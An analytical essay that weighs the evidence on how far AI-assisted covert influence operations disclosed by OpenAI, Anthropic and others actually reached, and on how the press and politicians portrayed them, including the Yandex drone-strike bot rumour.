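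Fish Food ended up at the top of Category 3 because mainstream news outlets did not pick up its content. One user in the operation also had ChatGPT edit proposals for election interference in Africa that involved local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals.

### Dark Clark

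OpenAI disclosed its first Category 5 operation on 8 October 2026. The operation is named after "Mia Clark", an invented woman who appeared to run the Social Research Center, a Latin American research centre whose staff did not know they worked for Russians. The operators used her name to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026).

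The centre described itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and published more than 60 articles, many with original research. The people behind the International Burke Institute put in much less effort. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies. But the evidence for the Category 5 rating comes mainly from a series of hoaxes that the centre's operators spread in Peru, Ecuador and Bolivia.

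The Peruvian hoax went furthest. The operators said that in May 2026 they emailed schools from an address that seemed to belong to Lima's regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose memory divides Ukrainians and Poles. They reported to their superiors that some schools had complied and sent back photographs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) recounts that OpenAI then found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

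Johnson (2026) described the others in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*. In March, the fact-checking outlet Lupa Media reported on a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. The operators also spread a fake recording of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. In May, during anti-government protests in Bolivia, they released another fake recording, in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. The government denied it.

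#### Does this amount to a 5?

Nimmo's 2020 definition of Category 5 requires a celebrity, politician or other high-profile figure to repeat the material. In his examples, such as Jeremy Corbyn holding up the leaked trade documents, famous people believed what they were passing on. A government that denies a story, or a journalist who debunks it, does not fit this pattern.

The Polish politician is a closer match. If the politician believed the school events were genuine Ukrainian extremism, an elected official was passing on the operation's story. But the example is modest, because Nimmo ranked politicians above newspapers for the extra coverage they bring, and this reaction appeared in stories the press was already running.

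Without counting the reaction, the operation would rate a 4 for its press coverage. One could also argue for a 6, on the grounds that the schools that held the events took concrete action because of the operation, and Nimmo put the tiny Houston rallies in that category. But the claim that the schools acted on the operators' email comes from the operators themselves, and OpenAI warned that they took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

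For example, the operators took credit for a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and for anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. Earlier reporting had linked both to Politology, a successor to the influence operations of the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary force. OpenAI could not tell whether the operators belonged to Politology or were taking credit for someone else's work.

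#### Denials as evidence of spread

When officials decide whether to deny a rumour, they consider how much harm it could do as well as how far it has spread. A rumour that La Paz is about to lose its water during protests is worth denying even if only a few hundred people have heard it. Fact-checkers, too, may take up a video because it is dangerous or because one reader asked about it. Johnson wrote that fact-checks and official denials tend to come when a story grows so big that the authorities have to respond, which is sometimes true.

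A denial shows that the story spread beyond the operators' own accounts, because somebody outside noticed it and told the government or the press, but it is poor evidence of how many people the story reached. It also complicates later measurement, since some people will first hear about the water rumour from the government's statement. The useful figure would be the number of people who heard the recording before the denial.

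#### How little ChatGPT wrote

The highest-rated operation in the table was among those that used AI least for its public material. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to create campaign content. They mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for unnamed superiors, as NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) also noted. The reports covered matters such as pay scales and whom to hire or fire.

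There were exceptions. According to Antoniuk, the operators had ChatGPT create fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of these circulated online. This is the closest AI comes to the events behind the rating. But a person could write a script for a one-minute recording almost as quickly, and the operators still needed an actor or another tool to voice it.

The operators may have produced more content with another company's model, but the available evidence suggests that they relied mainly on forged letters, fake recordings and a front organisation with real employees. Russian operatives had used all of these methods before language models existed. OpenAI wrote that Dark Clark and the Iranian operation it disclosed on the same day "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

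### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operation depended on persuading editors. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to refine long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to draft emails offering them to publications. Between July 2025 and October 2026, almost 100 articles appeared under the seven names in roughly a dozen outlets. Each invented journalist published about one article per month, an ordinary pace for a freelance commentator.

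The outlets that ran the campaign's articles were small or medium-sized and mostly covered international affairs. One had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that is an upper limit on its Facebook audience for an article, and the actual readership could be a tiny fraction of it. OpenAI put the campaign in Category 4 because it reached mainstream media, but many of the articles drew few comments or reactions on social media.

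The quality of the placements also varied. One invented journalist posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political website. Bot Mutiny reported that staff do not review these posts before publication, so they are closer to social media posts than to articles that an editor chose. Other articles appeared in outlets such as the UK-based Middle East Monitor. OpenAI's total also includes syndicated copies, so some articles may have passed only one editor before appearing in several places. Nimmo excludes web-only outlets from Category 4, which might rule out some of the dozen.

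The same operators also used ChatGPT to write political comments in English and Persian. OpenAI found few likes, views or replies, and put the commenting in Category 2. Comparing the comments with the articles is in one way more informative than the Fish Food tweets, because the same people used the same model for both. Only the articles got into outlets that real readers visit. The articles and comments differed in length and purpose, so this is not a controlled test, but it again suggests that distribution mattered more than who or what did the writing.

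AI may have helped with distribution here, however. Darren Linvill, who co-directs a centre for media forensics at Clemson University, argued that AI gave the operators language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. An editor who would have rejected clumsy English might accept a fluent article. Among the 15 cases, this is the most plausible way AI could have widened an operation's reach. Testing it would require knowing how often the operators' pitches failed with and without ChatGPT.

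In the No Bell operation, a user who was probably in Russia wrote articles about African politics, many of which appeared under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen in Norway. OpenAI found 53 articles online with his byline, including one in South Africa's Sunday Independent, but no credible evidence that he existed. His photograph matched one on a St Petersburg law student's profile. One article argued that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user told ChatGPT that the point was to annoy Donald Trump's team.

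### What platform figures add

One of No Bell's Facebook Pages had about 3,000 followers, and three newer ones had almost none. Meta, which gave OpenAI the lead that exposed the operation, later banned the Pages.

Even these small numbers may overstate the operation's reach. The Page "Kenya Watchtower" was originally called "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators bought it from an unrelated supplier. Some followers of such a Page may have joined years earlier, when it was about something else.

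Takedowns make reach harder to measure because they remove the evidence along with the accounts. The Chinese campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi lost almost 200 accounts in its first few days, according to the operator's status report. Among the posts that remained, the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. The deleted accounts may have reached more people, but they had only days to do so. X had also suspended the accounts that spread false claims about stolen ChatGPT data, apparently without prompting from OpenAI. Those accounts were only months old and had few or no followers.

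The number of accounts that a social media company removes measures an operation's effort, and an operation with many accounts may still reach almost nobody. The Malaysian platform managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X, but Anthropic found no evidence that its material spread into any authentic community.

That case also shows how an operator can manufacture reach figures. The software let operators set how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million on the account of Malaysia's prime minister. The operators' dashboard showed figures in the millions for a senior official. Anthropic could not verify them, but a client who saw the dashboard would have thought the politician was popular and the campaign successful. An outsider who took the view counts on X at face value could make the same mistake.

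### Borrowed audiences

When OpenAI published its first batch of cases in May 2024, Nimmo said that AI did not solve operators' main problem, distribution, and that they still had to put the material in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024). The cases from 2026 fit this view well.

The French agency published nearly 90 times as many articles as the Iranian operators placed, on news websites it had built itself, and used around 250 fake accounts on X to comment on the articles. Its network stayed in Category 2, while the Iranians reached Category 4 with a modest number of articles in established publications.

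OpenAI has likewise concluded, from the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed since 2024, that operations that get material into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake social media accounts. If the ratings are the measure of reach, this is partly true by definition, because mainstream coverage earns a 4 however few people read it. Audience figures would be independent evidence, but they are much scarcer. The evidence for the Iranian articles is a follower count and a general lack of reactions, and there are no readership figures for the Argentinian articles in Trolling Stone.

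Existing social media followings are better documented. Apart from Rybar's own channels, many of the undeclared accounts that posted Fish Food's material had tens of thousands of followers. The Telegram channels connected with the International Burke Institute operation had 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers each, while the institute's own accounts had few.

State media outlets had the widest authentic reach in Anthropic's cases. Four people working for Russian outlets, including Sputnik and the television network RT, used Claude to translate, shorten and polish material. Anthropic matched one item to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views and confirmed that at least one piece of text went out in a Russian broadcast. It could not tell what share of the outlets' output involved Claude. RT would have had the same viewers without AI, so AI's contribution there was probably to save staff time.

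The Central African case is harder to classify. The operative in Bangui, the country's capital, fed daily scripts to Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner Group had created and funded in 2017. On a strict reading of Nimmo's rules, broadcasting on a station that belongs to the operation does not count as a breakout, because that is where the material was planted. Anthropic treated the Iranian exiles' television and radio this way and left them in Category 2. The Central African operation's Category 4 rating is better supported by the local news outlets that carried its content. The operators also got material onto the national broadcaster by giving journalists places on a Russian training scheme in return for airtime, which is closer to a purchase than to organic spread.

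Many operators without an outlet try to look as if they have one. OpenAI (2025) described articles promoting an operation's own brand, Newstop Africa, by listing it alongside legitimate news organisations. The Trolling Stone Pages and the French agency's websites were also attempts to look like an outlet. AI made them cheap to produce, but they started with no readers.

The organisations with real access to newsrooms often acquired it before they had AI. Anthropic linked the operative in Bangui to Politology, whose work the Dark Clark operators claimed as their own. Lautman described leaked documents showing that Politology's staff recruited journalists, paid local media to publish stories and worked with political figures across Africa and Latin America. She also reported that All Eyes on Wagner had found invoices for Politology's subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude, but nobody has established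 that those subscriptions were connected to Dark Clark. If the two operations share an owner, that organisation accounts for two of the five highest ratings in the table, and its radio station in Bangui was on the air about five years before ChatGPT existed.

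## Which operations do the disclosures miss?

The 15 rated operations are those that OpenAI and Anthropic could see, recognised and chose to publish. Investigators probably miss some kinds of operation far more often than others, so the published cases can be unrepresentative even if every figure in them is right.

### Models that leave no trace

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so the developer has no prompts to read or accounts to ban.

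OpenAI learned about the reported use of local models in the Chinese "cyber special operations" only because one user had ChatGPT polish the status reports. OpenAI could not confirm the claim, but the posts it matched to the campaigns did not appear to come from its own models. If the user had also used a local model for the status reports, OpenAI would have had nothing to trace.

Social media platforms can catch operations that run on local models because they look at how accounts behave, regardless of how the posts were written. Meta identified some form of generative AI, from profile photos to automated video, in every influence network in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). But platforms can monitor only their own services. An operator who writes articles with a local model and emails them to newspapers may leave nothing for an AI company or a platform to find.

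Nobody knows how many operators work this way. OpenAI could not tell why the group behind the data-centre posts used ChatGPT, which is not available in China, instead of a Chinese model.

### Fake accounts are easier to catch

Meta removes networks for coordinating false identities. It found the ones in its August 2026 report through the accounts' behaviour, technical traces and connections to each other. These methods work well against a network of a thousand invented people, but much less well against an article by an invented journalist in a real newspaper, because the newspaper's accounts are genuine.

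Anthropic also feeds what it learns from each investigation into its automated detection, which should make the system better at spotting operations like those it has already caught. Careless operators are easier to identify, too. Staff of the three Iranian propaganda institutions hid their location from Anthropic but repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were.

An invented example shows how much uneven detection can matter. Suppose 100 operations are under way, of which 60 rely on fake accounts and 40 get their material into established outlets. Investigators catch 70% of the fake-account operations and 20% of the outlet operations, and disclose every one they catch.

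| | Under way | Disclosed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Established outlets | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| **Outlets' share** | **40%** | **16%** | **64%** |

Someone who read all 50 disclosures would conclude that about one in six operations uses established outlets, but the true figure is two in five. This undercount also makes the operations' average reach look lower than it is. If every fake-account operation rates 2 on the Breakout Scale and every outlet operation rates 4, the disclosed operations average 2.3 and the full set averages 2.8.

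The real catch rates are unknown, and the gap could be smaller than this. Outlet operations may be harder to catch, but they leave published articles that anyone can search for, as OpenAI did for the 53 by Dr Godsin.

### Caught before they found an audience

Anthropic wrote that it stopped several operations before they could attract an audience. Meta's systems also usually block the adverts of Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, before anyone sees them. In a report under the European Union's disinformation code, Meta wrote that it had removed campaigns in Poland and Belarus in the second half of 2025 before they built authentic audiences.

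These operations had low reach partly because defenders disrupted them, so their reach does not show how far the operators would have got otherwise. Operations that ran for longer are better evidence, and one of Anthropic's own cases may be among them. Anthropic wrote that it had disrupted the French agency's network of fake news sites early, but the sites were already publishing near-identical articles on 11 September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards. The network was therefore public for at least eleven weeks and had thousands of articles with which to attract readers. That is a short life for a news site, but long enough for the lack of engagement to suggest that the operation was ineffective.

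Some operations build a following before anyone removes them. Meta's August 2026 report describes a network whose Facebook Pages had about 184,200 followers. It was run from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients. The operators spent around $21,400 on adverts. They used patriotic, non-political adverts to attract real people, then put political posts in those people's feeds.

A disclosure also covers an operation's audience only up to the day of publication, although the operation may continue. Doppelganger's activity on Meta's services stopped in late January 2026 and resumed in March with a new target, Hungary, shortly before its election. An operation that returns under another name can gain an audience that no one adds to the original total.

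### Chosen for publication

Five of the 15 rated operations reached Category 4 or higher, all through news outlets or broadcasters. That third of the sample is twice the outlets' share of disclosures in the invented example. One possible reason for the difference is that companies do not publish everything they catch. Anthropic, for example, picked its most notable cases and wrote that they "aren't typical misuse".

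Suppose the investigators in the example publish all eight outlet operations, because a hoax in a newspaper makes a good case study, but only 14 of the 42 fake-account operations. Outlets then make up 36% of the published cases, which is close to the true 40% only because one bias has cancelled another, and a reader cannot tell that this has happened. Selection does not always favour reach, either. Anthropic also published the Kenyan tweets, which apparently reached no real people.

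Google publishes many more cases than AI companies do, but in much less detail. One entry in its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) reports that Google closed 110 YouTube channels linked to Chile that supported one candidate in Colombia's presidential election and criticised another, but gives no viewing figures. Because Google's list has no audience data, it cannot serve as a broader check on the AI companies' fuller disclosures.

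In principle, outsiders could estimate the number of missed operations from the overlap between disclosers, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one company finds 20 operations, another finds 15, and five are on both lists. The first company found a third of the second's operations, so if the two searches were independent, it probably found about a third of all operations, which would put the total at about 60.

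However, the searches are not independent. Meta gave OpenAI the lead on No Bell, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan tweets. Shared leads increase the overlap between the lists, which makes the estimated total too low. With ten operations on both lists instead of five, the estimate falls from 60 to 30. Both figures leave out operations that neither company could ever see.

### Operators' reports to their superiors

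Some of the most vivid details in the disclosures come from status reports that operators pasted into a chatbot, and the people who wrote those reports had reason to exaggerate. OpenAI wrote that it could not prove or disprove all the claims in the Chinese "cyber special operations" reports. Only the platforms have the evidence for some claims, and others concern offline events, such as officers allegedly posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident.

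Some of the user's claims can be checked. The user described a campaign to convince people that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, using a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service reported in October 2023 that such posts had spread that August. This supports the claim that the campaign took place, but is little evidence of its effect. The user also claimed that thousands of abusive complaints had led X to restrict the account of another dissident, Hui Bo. OpenAI found the account restricted in November 2025, but only X knows why.

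The user recorded that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts, or under three in a thousand, had received over 300 shares or comments. This is the user's most believable claim, because someone trying to impress a superior had little reason to understate the result, unless the unit was asking for more staff. Some of the engagement on the most successful posts may also have come from the unit's own accounts.

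Reports can exaggerate an operation's size as well as its success. OpenAI's estimate that at least hundreds of people work on these operations is based on the same user's reports, including a claim of 300 operators in one province. A large staff makes an operation sound more formidable, but it would not show that the operation had a large effect.

### The disclosers' own interests

In June 2026, OpenAI disclosed two campaigns related to its business. One criticised American data centres, which OpenAI needs and has tried to raise money to build. Accounts connected to the other spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. In CyberScoop's *OpenAI: 'Likely' Chinese influence operation*, Johnson wrote that OpenAI "is not a neutral party", but noted that the company did not blame foreign propaganda for opposition to data centres.

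OpenAI said it published its findings to help industry, governments, civil society and the public recognise and disrupt foreign manipulation of legitimate debates. It thought the campaigns mattered because Chinese operators were testing messages against AI infrastructure, which it called "a foundation of US technological leadership". It compared them to a 2022 Chinese campaign against Lynas Rare Earths, an Australian company that planned a processing plant in Texas. The comparison is reasonable, since Chinese operators have attacked companies in strategic industries before. But it is also convenient for a company that wants data centres built, and it makes campaigns with almost no visible audience seem more important.

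Outsiders can look up the posts on X, but only OpenAI has the prompts that connect them to users in China. The attack on OpenAI is less firmly tied to those users, because the accounts involved did not appear to post text from ChatGPT. OpenAI described a link between these accounts and the tariff campaign as likely, because accounts from the two groups interacted and on one occasion quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours.

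Outside commentators mostly accepted that the campaigns had little reach and warned against reading more into them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) reported that independent researchers still found the evidence of coordinated Chinese interference thin. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, counted OpenAI's cases among several ineffective bot farms and doubted that the Chinese Communist Party had directed them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that the disclosure echoed recent rhetoric from others in the tech industry. Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, told CyberScoop that the debate predated the operation and that he had seen no sign the operation succeeded.

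OpenAI has conflicting interests. It gains if opposition to the data centres it builds looks foreign, but it also gains if misuse of ChatGPT looks ineffective and well policed. Anthropic has the same interest in how misuse of Claude looks, which gives both companies a reason to welcome low ratings. Outsiders can check some ratings against public view counts, so a company's interests probably influence which cases it publishes and how it frames them more than they influence the figures.

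Security firms have their own commercial interests, because they sell protection against the threats they describe. In July 2026, the *New York Times* covered an analysis of foreign posts about data centres by Alethea, which sells "threat intelligence and narrative risk" services. Alethea warned that the activity could lead to stalled permits if left unchecked. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) found that nearly all the examples were translated, reposted or reframed work by American journalists and researchers. When asked, Alethea said that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact".

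### Who still publishes

Meta has reported on influence operations since 2017, but it now does so less often. It published quarterly threat reports until May 2025. That August, it announced a change of format, and its next report, in December, covered two quarters. It published two more reports, in March and August 2026.

Meta's running totals of the networks it has found and removed are 53 from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China. A country whose operators work mainly on other platforms will therefore have a low total, and a large network counts the same as a handful of accounts.

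Google has kept publishing its disclosures quarterly. The series was still called the *TAG Bulletin* in January 2026, when Google updated the edition for the last quarter of 2025, and is now called the *Influence Operations Bulletin*.

Governments could supply evidence that companies lack. However, the US government may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations, Jackson said in the podcast *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). Some European governments are expanding their capacity. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) mentions an OECD report on how the Netherlands could set up a dedicated unit, modelled on those in France, Lithuania and Sweden.

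Independent researchers can also see much less of X than they could when it was Twitter and the text of posts was cheaper and easier to collect. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University partly got around this in their study of invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, by relying mainly on "social listening" tools, which can count posts without giving access to the text of every one.

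To follow a false story that Zelenskyy had bought a yacht, for example, they counted the posts that mentioned him and the share of those containing the word "yacht". That share was close to zero for weeks before the story appeared, so a sudden rise showed how much of the conversation about him the story had taken over. They also read a large sample of full posts to check their interpretation of the counts. The method works well for a known story with a distinctive word, but it cannot find an operation that nobody has noticed.

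## What do the public, the press and politicians believe these operations achieve?

In polls, large majorities say they worry about falsehoods online. Pollsters ask much less often whether an influence operation changed anything, so surveys are better evidence of how threatened people feel than of what they think a campaign achieved.

### Worry and belief in an effect

In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the spread of false information online was a major threat to their country, a minor threat or no threat. In the median country, 72% called it a major threat. The question covered all false information online, whoever posted it, and someone could give that answer without believing that any falsehood had yet changed an election.

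In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, 58% of respondents said they were concerned about what is real and what is fake in online news. In the United States, 73% did. Respondents most often identified online influencers and national politicians as posing a major threat of false or misleading information, at 47% each. Much of the worry is therefore about people who post under their own names, not about influence operations.

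Pew surveyed 9,720 American adults about two months before the 2024 presidential election. It found that 57% were extremely or very concerned that people trying to influence the election would use AI to create and spread misleading information about the candidates. Because Pew asked about what might happen, the answers do not show what respondents later thought had happened.

A Gallup poll from August 2018 came closer to measuring perceived impact, although it predates modern AI models, because it asked whether Russian interference had changed the outcome of the 2016 election as well as whether it had happened. Three quarters of Americans thought that Russia had interfered, but only 39% thought that the interference had changed the outcome, while 36% thought it had not. Even this question was broad, since "interference" included the hacking of Democratic emails as well as posts by fake accounts.

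None of these questions mentioned a specific disclosed operation. Such a question would be hard to write because few respondents will have heard of Dark Clark, so the pollster would have to describe it. Respondents might call the operation powerful if they learned that a Russian hoax had drawn a reaction from a member of the European Parliament, but not if they learned that its operators took credit for other people's work. A pollster could give each description to half the sample and measure how much the answers differed.

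### June 2026: headlines about a Category 1 operation

Press coverage is easier to compare with the evidence, because a reader can check an article against the disclosure it reports. In June 2026 OpenAI disclosed two Chinese campaigns with almost no audience, and in October 2026 it disclosed the widest-reaching operation it had found.

In June, under the heading "Impact", OpenAI rated the campaigns Category 1 and reported that most of the posts had little or no observable engagement. But only about 60 of the roughly 320 words under that heading deal with reach. The rest explain why the activity "should raise concerns", mainly by comparing it with earlier Chinese campaigns against rare earth companies. OpenAI also noted that the activity came soon after a Communist Party meeting that had made AI an industrial priority. The report's title, which announced that the operations "are targeting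 AI debates in the US", did not indicate that they had failed.

Many journalists reported the low rating anyway. The headline of PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* also said that the operation "achieved basically nothing". A Reuters story, which the South China Morning Post ran as *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026), gave the same finding in its second paragraph, in a sentence that also called the case a sign of "how central generative AI is becoming" in influence campaigns. AI may be becoming central to how operators work, but that is not evidence that it helps them reach anyone.

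Several headlines were more alarming than their articles. The worst mismatch was SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*. OpenAI had not claimed this, and the article itself reported that the campaigns gained little traction, so anyone who read only the headline would have learned the opposite of the finding.

Smaller changes in wording had a similar effect. OpenAI wrote that the operators had promoted their messages "in an attempt to manipulate a legitimate debate". The Indian news agency IANS kept that phrase in its first sentence, but its headline, *China-linked operators manipulating debate around American AI, wider tech policies* (2026), left out the word "attempt". Bloomberg's headline said the accounts "fuel" the pushback against data centres. *OpenAI says fake accounts from China tried to turn Americans against data centres* (Moon, 2026)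 kept the meaning by including the word "tried". *How China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to sway Americans on 2 issues* (Viviani, 2026) could describe either an aim or a result.

Headline writers also simplified who was responsible. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) attributed the operation to the country. OpenAI had written that one group probably worked for a private company with provincial government clients, and that it could not identify the other group's institution. Unlike most outlets, TechSpot did say in its headline that the campaign used facts that "happen to be true".

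### October 2026: headlines about Categories 4 and 5

The October disclosure included an operation that had spread beyond its original audience, prompting press stories in two countries and official denials. Yet some coverage of the disclosure left out this evidence of spread and exaggerated the role of AI.

The AFP report that ran in The Straits Times as *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) did not mention the Breakout Scale ratings. Its second paragraph presented the case as showing how easily states can use AI to spread sophisticated propaganda "on a mass scale". But the Iranian operators had placed almost 100 articles in about 15 months, and the Russians had used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI credited AI only with making "some of the workflows easier".

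*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026), a CyberScoop article, did give the ratings, but the line below its headline described them as "4 and 5 out of 6 for severity". The scale rates how far an operation spread, and severity also depends on what effect that spread had. The article left out the Category 2 rating for the Iranian operators' social media comments, so readers saw only the more successful half of that operation. The photo caption was about Russian and Iranian preferences in the 2024 US presidential election, although the Russian operation had focused on Latin America.

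Shortening a quotation for a headline can also broaden its claim. OpenAI called the Latin American research centre the most complex attempt "to run a front identity" that it had disrupted. In the headline of CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026), this became the "most complex" influence operation attempt, a much broader category.

NPR's story was more careful. It had a plain headline about OpenAI catching Russians and Iranians, and it opened with claims of success but attributed them to the operators. NPR also cited a report by a Peruvian outlet, Extra, that one school did hold an event featuring the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera, as the Russians had said. This confirms the event, but not that the fake email caused it. NPR also found that the Polish politician who reacted had suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.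 NPR left out OpenAI's warning that the operators' claims "cannot be taken at face value", which Bot Mutiny quoted alongside all three ratings.

Readers who saw only SlashGear's headline in June and NPR's in October would probably have ranked the two disclosures in the wrong order, because the headlines made the Category 1 campaigns appear to have changed American opinion and the Category 5 operation appear to be chatbot misuse.

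These articles are not a representative sample, and editors rather than reporters often write the headlines. A proper study would collect every article about a large set of disclosures and ask readers who had not seen the ratings how large an effect each article implied. If the press were following the evidence, the implied effect would rise with the rating. The headlines from June and October suggest that the link is weak, but a dozen articles are too few to establish this.

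### Is opposition to data centres foreign-driven?

PC Gamer reported in June that American politicians who favour data centres were "already seizing on" the idea that hidden foreign interference drives opposition to AI. It predicted that disclosures such as OpenAI's would reinforce this idea regardless of their findings. It did not name the politicians or quote their evidence.

The claim is that foreign operators post about data centres and that their posts explain why Americans object to the centres. OpenAI has good evidence for the first part, because it matched text and images from ChatGPT accounts to posts on X. The same disclosure is evidence against the second part, because OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operators' own activity and described them as exploiting "existing public concerns". Alethea analysed foreign posts but did not try to measure their impact.

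Opposition to data centres is also far too widespread for campaigns of this size to explain. In a Gallup poll cited by SlashGear, more Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home than a nuclear power plant. Foreign operators would have had to reach a large share of the public to produce that result, and the posts OpenAI found reached hardly anyone. Investigators may have missed a much larger operation, but a politician who relies on that possibility is guessing without evidence.

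The operators had ChatGPT draw comic strips based on a legitimate regional newspaper's report about capacity auctions, in which a power grid operator pays for electricity supply to be available in future. If X had deleted every fake account on the first day, residents could still have read that report and the prices in it. Nothing OpenAI published suggests that the debate would have been different without those accounts.

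Politicians have treated research on foreign influence differently over time. DiResta helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project started at Stanford that its critics have portrayed as a proxy for government censorship. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, she says the State Department's Global Engagement Center sent the project 15 tips relevant to its election work, none of which included a request to censor anything. She argues that politicising such research has affected people's ability to understand foreign influence, which is now "front and center" in the data-centre debate.

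### The Yandex strikes

In October 2026, a rumour about Russian influence operations spread much further than most of the operations that AI companies have disclosed. Between 7 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian technology company best known for its search engine. Within a day of the third strike, people on X claimed that the attacks had silenced Russian-run accounts posting about Western politics. They pointed to communities around the German party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), Donald Trump's MAGA movement, the British party Reform UK, and critics of the American scientist Anthony Fauci.

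Six of the most widely shared posts had 6.3 million views between them, according to Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*. That is roughly 40 times the views of the most popular tweet that OpenAI traced to the Fish Food operation. View counts don't show how many people saw the posts or the tweet, and some viewers of each will have been sceptical.

#### The chart

The evidence people cited most often was a chart from Cloudflare Radar, a public dashboard of internet traffic, which showed that automated traffic from Yandex's network had fallen to 0.4% of its recent peak on 11 October. The fall was real, but it had little to do with fake accounts. Most of that traffic comes from Yandex's crawler, the software that visits web pages so that the search engine can list them. When Yandex goes offline, this traffic drops regardless of what Russian accounts on X are doing.

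As people shared the chart, their claims about it moved further from what it showed. One version, with 674,000 views, placed Reform UK's logo beside the chart and claimed that the party's traffic had collapsed, although the chart contained no data about Reform UK.

#### Politicians and newspapers repeat it

Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, posted a different chart on 11 October. It showed daily activity around the AfD falling by 30% and then by 56%, with no platform or source listed. Zdechovský wrote that the figures would be telling if confirmed. The next day the French newspaper Le Parisien repeated his claim under a headline about a collapse in pro-Trump and pro-AfD activity.

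The same thing happened on a smaller scale at a French technology site. Bernard (2026) stated in his headline, *Les bots pro-AfD s'éteignent... après la destruction de datacenters en Russie*, that pro-AfD bots were going dark after the destruction of data centres in Russia. In the text he was more cautious, citing reports by internet users for the decline. He added that the decline would strengthen accusations of Russian interference, and noted that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had just accused Moscow of interfering in the 2016 Brexit referendum.

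Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, also promoted the theory, according to DiResta's *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (2026). He had an obvious reason to welcome it, since it presented a strike on a search company as a victory over Russian propaganda. Many ordinary users supported the theory from their own experience, reporting fewer hostile replies and a more pleasant atmosphere. DiResta pointed out that these were impressions, not measurements of what had changed.

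If an influence operation had planted this story, it would fall in Category 5 under Nimmo's rules, because a newspaper and a head of state both repeated it.

#### What the counts showed

Graphika tested the claims against the political communities it follows and against public counts from Reddit. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4% fewer than the 42,040 that 1,037 accounts had published a week earlier. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. If activity had fallen by the 56% on Zdechovský's chart, Graphika would have counted about 18,500 posts.

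The 4% dip is within the normal swings, but those swings could also hide a real loss of accounts. If a tenth of the posts had come from Russian accounts that suddenly stopped, the drop could have looked like an ordinary quiet Sunday. A loss of busy automated accounts should show up among a community's active accounts and heaviest posters, but Graphika found that none of the communities named in the viral posts had lost either. The clearest declines it saw were in Russian-speaking spaces.

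Graphika sells this kind of monitoring, and outsiders cannot easily repeat its analysis, but a second organisation reached a similar result with a different method. LetsData, which monitors disinformation, examined bot networks already linked to Russia and found that they had kept their usual weekly rhythm after the strikes (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). One network that had earlier spread fake copies of the German newspaper Die Welt was now promoting a fake version of the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform. LetsData's evidence is more direct than Graphika's because it concerns the suspected accounts themselves, not the wider communities in which they might be hiding.

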